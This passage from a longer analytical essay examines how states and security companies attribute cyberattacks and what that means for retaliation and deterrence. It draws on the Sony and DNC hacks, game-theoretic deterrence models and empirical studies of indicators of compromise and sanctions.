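Publishing more evidence can reveal how a government obtained it. Schneier, in *Attack Attribution and Cyber Conflict*, gives the hypothetical examples of NSA recordings of phone calls about the Sony hack and evidence that Kim Jong-un approved the plan. Goldsmith (2015), in *Quick Responses to Schneier on Attribution in the Sony Hack*, adds that other countries would learn to hide their tracks better, so a government might sensibly accept some disbelief over a relatively mild attack. TaoSecurity's *What Does "Responsibility" Mean for Attribution?* (2014) raises the privacy concern that people who demand higher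 standards of attribution are in effect asking for less anonymity. 38 North's *North Korea and Sony* (2015) mentions that some experts believed the United States could by then identify the attacker in more than two out of three cases. Even if they were right, the public could not tell whether Sony was one of those cases.

The FBI released slightly more in January 2015, when it said that the hackers had occasionally exposed internet addresses that only North Korea used. American prosecutors presented a fuller case in September 2018, when they unsealed an affidavit of more than 170 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It traced the email and social media accounts behind the attack. North Korea answered that no such person existed. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for the insider theory. The sceptics were very probably wrong about the culprit, but they were right that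 the FBI's first announcement gave outsiders too little evidence to judge its claim. Goldsmith (2014) predicted in *The Consequences of Credible Doubt About the USG Attribution*, less than two weeks after that announcement, that the episode would increase the demand for evidence that the public could verify.

Lin doesn't expect any amount of evidence to make a state confess against its interests. When he revised the paper, he added that some denials may be partly sincere, based on conversations with experts from an unnamed major cyber power. Leaders ask their technical experts about an accusation. The experts answer, correctly, that evidence from one incident viewed in isolation is never definitive, and the leaders repeat this publicly.

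### When a company makes the accusation

A government can avoid some of these problems if a security company publishes its findings first. Mandiant's report on APT1 was an early example, and Lin lists others by FireEye, Novetta and CrowdStrike. Such reports contain nothing classified, so independent analysts can examine them, and officials can cite them without revealing the government's sources or formally adopting the findings. Companies also provide more investigators, and because victims invite them in, they often see technical evidence that governments cannot.

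But these company reports are also good advertising, which gives companies a reason to publish before their competitors do. The reports do not go through the process in which government agencies challenge one another's conclusions. Officials may also have hinted to former colleagues at a company where to look, in which case the company's agreement with the government is not independent confirmation. Lin adds that authoritarian governments tend to assume American companies say what Washington wants. If they do assume this, the diplomatic benefit of letting a company speak first is smaller than it appears.

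The hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, tested these arguments. CrowdStrike, which investigated the breach for the DNC, blamed Russia in June 2016. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was initially sceptical. His *On the Need for Official Attribution of Russia's DNC Hack* (2016) explains that companies and their clients both gain from blaming a foreign intelligence service, because the alternative explanation is often that an employee opened a malicious attachment. He also complains that companies publicise their conclusions but hide their methods, data and malware samples.

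Tait changed his mind within weeks, for mostly nontechnical reasons. Someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone hacker and published stolen documents, but he could not explain how he had broken in. Leaking documents in bulk to sway public opinion was also typical of Russian operations. The political scientist Thomas Rid then showed that the malware's control servers had also been used in a hack of the German parliament, which the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service had attributed to Russia.

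Other security companies examined the malware and the addresses that CrowdStrike had released, and reached the same conclusion. These competitors thus provided some of the scrutiny that Lin found missing, but they could do so only because CrowdStrike had published this evidence. Tait still wanted an official statement. Intelligence agencies can draw on spies and financial records, and they have no product to sell.

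### The official case against Russia

On 7 October 2016, shortly after Lin's paper appeared, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence announced that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the hacking. They offered little evidence except that the leaks fitted Russian methods and motives.

On 29 December, as President Obama imposed sanctions, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a technical report listing suspicious internet addresses. Critics pointed out that many belonged to shared services such as Tor, an anonymity network that anyone can use. Within days, a Vermont electricity company reported a suspected intrusion because an employee's computer had contacted a listed address, apparently while he was checking his Yahoo email.

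In their assessment of 6 January 2017, the intelligence agencies stated their judgments much more carefully. They expressed high confidence that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had passed stolen material to WikiLeaks, but the public version left out most of the supporting intelligence. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. A CIA review released in July 2025 found that high confidence in that judgment was unjustified.

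The public did not see a detailed case until 13 July 2018, when a grand jury indicted twelve named GRU officers. The indictment described how they sent deceptive emails and paid for servers. It also alleged that officers had used a Moscow server to search for English phrases a few hours before those phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. Russia denied the charges.

An indictment requires only probable cause, the second-lowest standard on Lin's list. No court has tested these charges, because the defendants are out of reach. The International Court of Justice gives little weight to indictments in general, since they contain one party's allegations. Yet this one told the public far more than the earlier statements did. The legal standards cover how sure an accuser must be, which is separate from how much evidence it must show the public. The sequence also fits Lin's prediction that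 policymakers would have to reveal information they would rather keep secret. But the indictment came from a special counsel's criminal investigation, so it is weak evidence that public doubt forced the disclosure.

Governments can also say nothing. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Many people blamed China, but the US government had not publicly accused it. Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), argue that more public attribution is not always better. They advise a government to consider how well it understands the operation and the group behind it, as well as the diplomatic situation, its allies' positions and the law. Lin similarly notes that an accusation brings demands for evidence, and perhaps for retaliation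 that officials think unwise. A government that stays silent may therefore still know who was responsible.

### Proposals for a neutral body

People might more readily believe an institution with no secrets to protect and nothing to sell. Lin describes two proposals for one. The Atlantic Council proposed a council of states that would agree on attributions, hear the accused state's defence and rule on damages. Lin dates this proposal to 2012, Eichensehr to 2014. In June 2016, Microsoft proposed a body of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, including some from each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Both proposals took the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

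In 2017, Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed an attribution organisation that would exclude states. Microsoft sponsored their research, and Lin formally critiqued a draft. The researchers argued that governments often make accusations for political reasons and then cannot share the evidence. The proposed organisation would publish its evidence and leave enforcement to others. The researchers conceded that it would fail in some cases that only government intelligence could solve.

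None of the three proposals has produced a working attribution body. In 2019 Microsoft helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which assists victims and investigates attacks, but the institute said it did not plan to attribute them to states. Lin had foreseen several of the obstacles, including states' reluctance to take part and the difficulty of choosing cases. Eichensehr adds that China has repeatedly called attribution nearly impossible and would be hard to recruit, and that much of the world would not trust the findings without countries like China. A central body might also be slow. She doubts the public would have heard the accusation against Russia over the DNC hack before the election if everyone who eventually made it had needed to agree first.

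### Whether states owe evidence

Eichensehr would add such a body to the existing mix of accusers, but she has more confidence in a legal rule. Under her proposal, a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack would have to publish enough evidence for others to crosscheck the claim, by repeating the analysis or combining it with what they already know. The evidence would have to make the claim more likely than not. This minimum would apply even if the accuser planned no further response, but a state could still choose not to accuse anyone publicly.

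She accepts that states have no legal duty to publish evidence for attacks below the level of an armed attack. Customary international law forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands often publish some evidence but insist that the law does not require it, which prevents the practice from becoming law. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but only as a voluntary norm.

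Eichensehr's best argument for requiring evidence concerns false accusations. Suppose the power fails in a city in state A, and A blames state B without giving evidence. B has nothing specific to refute. A can then cite B's supposed attack as proof that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and attack one itself. If the law required evidence, other states would have grounds to disregard A's claim. Supporters of the current position reply that publishing evidence exposes sources. Eichensehr answers that the detailed indictments show how much a government can safely release, and that evidence from companies can often replace secret intelligence.

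That answer works better for some steps of an attribution than for others. Outsiders can check malware and internet addresses, which may connect an intrusion to a machine or a known group. The evidence linking that group to a government may come from a spy or an intercepted message, which governments are least able to publish. Applying the rule to that step would prevent some true accusations, but exempting it would leave the most disputed part of the case unchecked. Eichensehr is willing to accept fewer accusations if the remaining ones are more credible. She also acknowledges that countries with weaker technical capabilities would find the rule harder to meet.

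Governments still vary widely in what they publish. In May 2025 the Czech government accused China of a campaign, begun in 2022, against an unclassified foreign ministry network. It cited a joint investigation by its security agencies but released little technical evidence, and China's embassy in Prague rejected the accusation. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's standard time. It published a technical report that described 42 hacking tools and likened one to DanderSpritz, a known NSA program. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the claim. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so anyone could have copied it. The resemblance therefore has the same weakness Goldsmith found in the FBI's evidence on Sony.

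The attack on Polish energy companies on 29 December 2025 better shows the value of crosschecking. The intruders damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a large heating and power plant. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, published a detailed report that linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group associated with Russia's FSB. The security company ESET, which had analysed the data-wiping malware, attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a unit of the GRU. Because both had published their reasoning, readers could see that they disagreed about which Russian service was responsible, and that CERT Polska relied mainly on infrastructure and ESET on code.

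## How attribution bears on retaliation and deterrence

A government may be sure enough of an attribution to accuse another country but not sure enough to retaliate. Lin argues that the confidence it needs depends on what it plans to do and to whom. Policymakers would usually want more confidence before firing a missile than before delivering a diplomatic protest. They would also want more before acting against a powerful country, or one with which the United States has many dealings, than against a weak or isolated one.

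Lin gives no figures, but a simple rule, which is not his, makes the claim exact. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, retaliating against the guilty party brings a benefit B and retaliating against an innocent one does harm C. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliating is better on average than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p exceeds C/(B + C). This threshold is 50% if B and C are equal and 90% if C is nine times B.

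Under this rule, severity alone does not raise the threshold, since a response twice as heavy that doubled both B and C would leave it unchanged. Lin's claim holds only if the harm from a mistake grows faster than the gain from a correct response. It usually does, because a government can apologise for a mistaken protest but cannot undo an air strike. The power of the accused affects both B and C, because a strong state can hit back whether or not it is guilty. If B is 10 and C is 30 against a weak state, the threshold is 75%. If a stronger state's reply would do 5 in harm either way, B falls to 5, C rises to 35 and the threshold becomes 87.5%. If the reply would do more than 10 in harm, B would be negative and no level of confidence would justify acting.

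*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a near mistake in 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its networks and at first blamed Iraq. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

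### When the law requires attribution

Some responses need no attribution, as Eichensehr (2021) explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*. A state may always use retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions that breach no treaty. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, and a state may take one only against the state that wronged it, to make it stop. Force in self-defence must answer an actual or imminent armed attack and be directed at the attacker. A victim therefore has to know who is responsible before it takes countermeasures or uses force.

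A victim that takes countermeasures also has to be right about who was responsible. According to the commentary to the International Law Commission's draft articles, a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If it has blamed the wrong country, even on good evidence, it has broken the law, and the country it hit may take countermeasures in return. This is stricter than the test of reasonableness that Lin applies to national security decisions. In terms of the rule above, the law adds to C for countermeasures but not for retorsion, which is probably one reason governments so often respond with sanctions and expulsions.

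The law does not require the victim to announce its conclusion. The victim may tell only the culprit, as President Obama reportedly did when he warned Vladimir Putin about election interference in September 2016, a month before the public accusation. But if other states see a countermeasure without knowing about the wrong that prompted it, they may mistake it for an unprovoked offence.

States also disagree about which acts are unlawful, and so about when they must attribute. Eichensehr imagines the United States disabling a criminal botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by entering its control servers in several countries. Britain holds that entering computers in another state does not in itself violate international law, and the United States leans toward this view, under which the operation needs no special justification. France and the Netherlands hold that such an entry may violate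 sovereignty, so the United States could justify it only as a countermeasure, after attributing the botnet to a state. In 2020 the US military's Cyber Command reportedly disrupted a botnet called TrickBot, although nobody had established whether its operators had links to the Kremlin.

American law also creates an incentive to attribute attacks to a state. A provision passed in 2018 lets Cyber Command act against "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. To act against anyone else, the president may have to rely on his constitutional powers or older authorisations for the use of force.

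### Speed against certainty

Analysts can often reach a confident judgment if they have weeks or months, but Lin considers it hard to reach one promptly. How much speed matters depends on the response. An administrator needs to block a hostile machine at once, while prosecutors can wait much longer. For example, a court sentenced the drug trafficker Benjamín Arellano Félix in 2012, 15 years after his 1997 indictment.

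Military force is harder to postpone. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, which the United States maintains would include a severe enough cyberattack, but it forbids a state to use force merely to punish an attack that is over. The longer a victim waits, the more its response looks like punishment. Lin sets no deadline, but thinks that after a decade or two a forceful "response" would count as a new and illegal use of force. Countermeasures have a similar problem, because they are meant to end a wrong that may already have ended. By the time a victim is sure enough of who attacked it to respond lawfully, it may be too late. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the Defense Department often could not establish in time that a state was responsible, and that countermeasures were then unavailable.

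Lin finds little evidence for or against the intuition that delay also weakens deterrence. The standard theory requires a threat to be credible and painful, but does not cover how soon the punishment must come. Criminologists have argued since 1764 that swift punishment deters best. Yet a 1987 experimental study suggested that people prefer to get a punishment over with, so dread may make a delayed one seem worse. A 2010 review concluded that the question was unresolved, and findings about criminals may not apply to governments, which may think differently. Delay can also leave a case to the next administration, which may be harsher or milder.

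Leaders may still act early, on weaker evidence than they would like, if silence would benefit the suspect or unsettle an ally. This fits the rule because B is the gain over doing nothing. If silence towards a guilty state would do a further 20 in harm, B rises from 10 to 30, and with C at 30 the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Public pressure to "do something" is a worse reason to hurry. Lin doubts that striking back quickly at an attacker's machines achieves much, so he regards such pressure as political. He advises leaders to resist it and explain why they are waiting. Leaders may also stay silent if they are unwilling to face the accused state's response to retaliation.

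### The attacker's odds

Attackers face uncertainty too, because they can never be sure of staying hidden. An attacker that has been identified will try not to repeat its mistakes, but it may not know which mistake exposed it. If it switches to new tools, its operators may use them badly and leave new clues. Lin writes that this risk of exposure "underpins the possibility of deterring hostile actions in cyberspace."

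Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker gains 10 from an intrusion and suffers a penalty of 40 if the victim identifies and punishes it. The penalty deters the attacker only if the chance of being identified and punished exceeds 25%. A victim that identifies the attacker 80% of the time but punishes it in only 30% of those cases will not deter the attack, because the overall chance of punishment is 24%.

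A heavier penalty may not help, because the victim will want more confidence before imposing it. Suppose the victim is confident enough to impose the penalty of 40 after 30% of attacks, but a penalty of 60 after only 15%. Using only the heavier penalty would cut the attacker's expected loss from 12 to 9, which is less than its gain.

Lin claims only that some threats of punishment can deter some attackers when attackers can't be certain of anonymity. If they could be certain, no such threat would deter them. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the actual risk of punishment is high enough to matter. A 1% risk of a penalty of 40, for example, would deter only attackers who stood to gain less than 0.4.

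Deterrence also requires that an adversary expect an acceptable outcome if it does not attack. Lin takes this condition from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence. If a state already has a 10% chance of being punished for other people's intrusions, the attack in the example remains worthwhile until the chance of punishment if it attacks exceeds 35%. Blaming the wrong state therefore lets the culprit escape and gives the innocent state less reason to refrain from attacking.

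Some attackers want the victim to know who they are. A state may leave clumsy traces on purpose to show a rival what it could do, or claim an attack openly and supply details that only the attacker would know. The victim would still check the claim, but confirming a claim is easier than identifying the attacker without one.

In August 2016 Cyber Command expressed interest in "loud" cyber weapons, which would carry a mark identifying their owner, much as a warplane carries national markings. Lin sees two technical problems. The mark must not help the victim's defences recognise the weapon before it acts, and other states must not be able to use the mark. One possible solution, which Lin does not discuss, is a digital signature that names the target and date and looks like random data until the owner reveals the key. Lin expects that the victim might still have to investigate even if the mark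 were unmistakable.

### Several suspects at once

In Baliga and colleagues' model, at most one of several potential attackers has an opportunity to attack at any time. The defender sees a signal, which represents all its evidence and may suggest an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong state. The defender retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt is high enough. The threshold is equivalent to C/(B + C), with y as the gain and 1 − y as the loss from a mistake.

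How guilty a suspect looks depends on the evidence and on how often other states attack. In an example with numbers that are not from the paper, a clue is three times as likely to appear if country Y attacked as if country X did. If both attack equally often, the clue makes Y 75% likely to be guilty. If X becomes three times as active, the same clue makes Y only 50% likely to be guilty. A defender that requires 60% certainty would then stop retaliating against Y, which could attack more freely. One state's aggression thus protects others from retaliation. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that retaliating against Russia and China after every attack would let North Korea and Iran act with impunity. The model also implies that a state planting a false flag will prefer to imitate an aggressive state, which fits the forged North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer.

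Better attribution usually reduces attacks in this model. The defender deters more attacks when it has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks whose perpetrators it can identify. But attacks can increase when the defender improves evidence that was already strong enough to make it retaliate.

In one example, the United States faces only North Korea. It receives a warning after three-quarters of North Korean attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. It retaliates only if a warning is at least 50% likely to be genuine. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of warnings. At that rate of attack, a warning is exactly 50% likely to be genuine.

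American analysts then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of its attacks. A warning with the snippet is now certain to be genuine, but one without it is only 40% likely to be, so the United States would stop retaliating for warnings without it. Retaliating only when the snippet appears would not deter North Korea, because the snippet exposes a quarter of attacks and North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until it is attacking at a third of its opportunities and a warning without the snippet is again 50% likely to be genuine.

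Attacks can also increase if the defender detects more of them but the evidence points to the wrong state. In another example, Iran begins to notice Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust its evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on the basis of that evidence. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which weakens the evidence against Israel as well. Israel's attack rate rises from 80% of its opportunities to 100%, and Saudi Arabia's rises from 50% to 100%.

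These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. Baliga and colleagues accept that an improvement attackers know nothing about can only help the defender, though they expect similar effects when attackers have partial knowledge. Lin observes that attackers often do not know what gave them away, so an improvement is less likely to hurt the defender in practice. Publishing evidence to convince sceptics raises that risk because it can show attackers what the defender is able to detect.

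Under the model, a defender should commit in advance to retaliating more after the clearest evidence, and possibly less after ambiguous evidence. It should also concentrate on the states whose behaviour a threat would change most, which may not be the most aggressive ones. The model does not cover escalation, since a wrongly accused state never strikes back. In a different model, from Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), the defender can advertise its ability to retaliate. This can deter an attacker, but in one equilibrium the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

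### Whether naming, charges and sanctions work

Nobody can count the intrusions that a threat of retaliation prevented. If recorded intrusions fall after an accusation, the attackers may have stopped or become better at hiding. Governments also tend to make accusations after the worst campaigns, when intrusions would probably have declined anyway.

The most encouraging case for deterrence is China's theft of trade secrets. In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the Chinese army, partly to deter others. In September 2015, under threat of sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would steal secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the China-based groups it tracked had broken into far fewer networks since mid-2014. But China was also reorganising its armed forces, and FireEye found the remaining intrusions more focused.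 Harvard Law School's *Security Breach* nevertheless calls deterrence "something of a dud" so far, because attacks have become so common.

Sanctions and charges have since become routine. Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, traces the American system to the response to the Sony hack and follows its use against North Korea, Russia, Iran and China. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert quoted in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024), thinks naming culprits has no effect when they "know you're not going to do anything". In the example of the attacker's odds, such culprits are likely to be identified but unlikely to suffer much for it.

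The best measurements test a narrower claim, made by American officials, that publishing technical details of an intrusion imposes costs on attackers by forcing them to replace their tools and servers. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) took lists of suspicious addresses, domains and files from two leading security companies and checked them against a year of traffic records from government networks, looking up to 150 days before and after publication. Of the listed items that appeared in the traffic, attackers had apparently abandoned 81% before the companies published them. The chance of seeing a given item on a given day fell by 3.2 percentage points after publication, but the statistical model explained only 8.2% of the variation. Publication may therefore have some effect, but it usually comes too late to cost attackers much, and an attacker who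 drops a server in response may rent another. The study did not test whether naming a government changes that government's policy.

Research on sanctions has a similar limit. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) compared payments through cryptocurrency addresses before and after the US Treasury listed them. Addresses sanctioned under its Russia programme moved almost $40 million in 553 transactions before listing and $162 in four transactions afterwards. But owners can open new addresses, and a drop in payments does not show that intrusions fell. Computer Weekly reported that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, found the practical impact of cyber sanctions "highly uneven". RUSI researcher Gonzalo Saiz said that sanctions can raise attackers' costs and disrupt what they rely on, but will not deter all malicious activity. Experts cited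 in Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* thought that late sanctions become largely symbolic. Their view, which is opinion rather than measurement, gives some support to the intuition about delay that Lin could not confirm.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that very damaging attacks were rare before AI was widely used. It credits investigators' success in identifying culprits, extradition, and governments that restrain their own hackers to avoid trouble abroad. This is plausible, but the paper does not separate the effect of attribution from that of the other factors. Accusations may also work slowly. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that repeated accusations can build a shared practice of condemning certain behaviour, even while attacks increase. On present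 evidence, naming culprits and imposing sanctions make some operations more expensive, but nobody has shown that they reduce intrusions overall.

### Misreading an intrusion in a nuclear crisis

In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Lin considers the danger that a cyberattack might prevent the United States from using its nuclear weapons when it meant to, and the danger that the United States might escalate by mistake. Officials could mistake an intrusion into American military computers for an attempt to disable nuclear weapons when the adversary had an unrelated purpose. Modern systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations increase such risks.

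In that case, investigators could correctly identify the machine, the perpetrator and the adversary but still be disastrously wrong about the purpose. Lin's three meanings of attribution do not cover this error, although judging an adversary's motive and intent comes close to covering it.

Lin also lists operations meant to provoke or catalyse a conflict. For instance, a third country might break into one nuclear power's command systems while posing as another nuclear power. The enormous harm of striking an innocent country is a strong reason to wait for better evidence. But leaders who feared they were about to lose control of their own weapons would also see enormous danger in waiting, which raises B and could bring the threshold back down.

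One scenario in Lin's book is a Cuban missile crisis in the age of Twitter, with unvetted information circulating. In another, an adversary announces that malware has compromised nuclear systems. Officials would know who was making the threat, but they might have to respond before their engineers could establish whether the malware existed.
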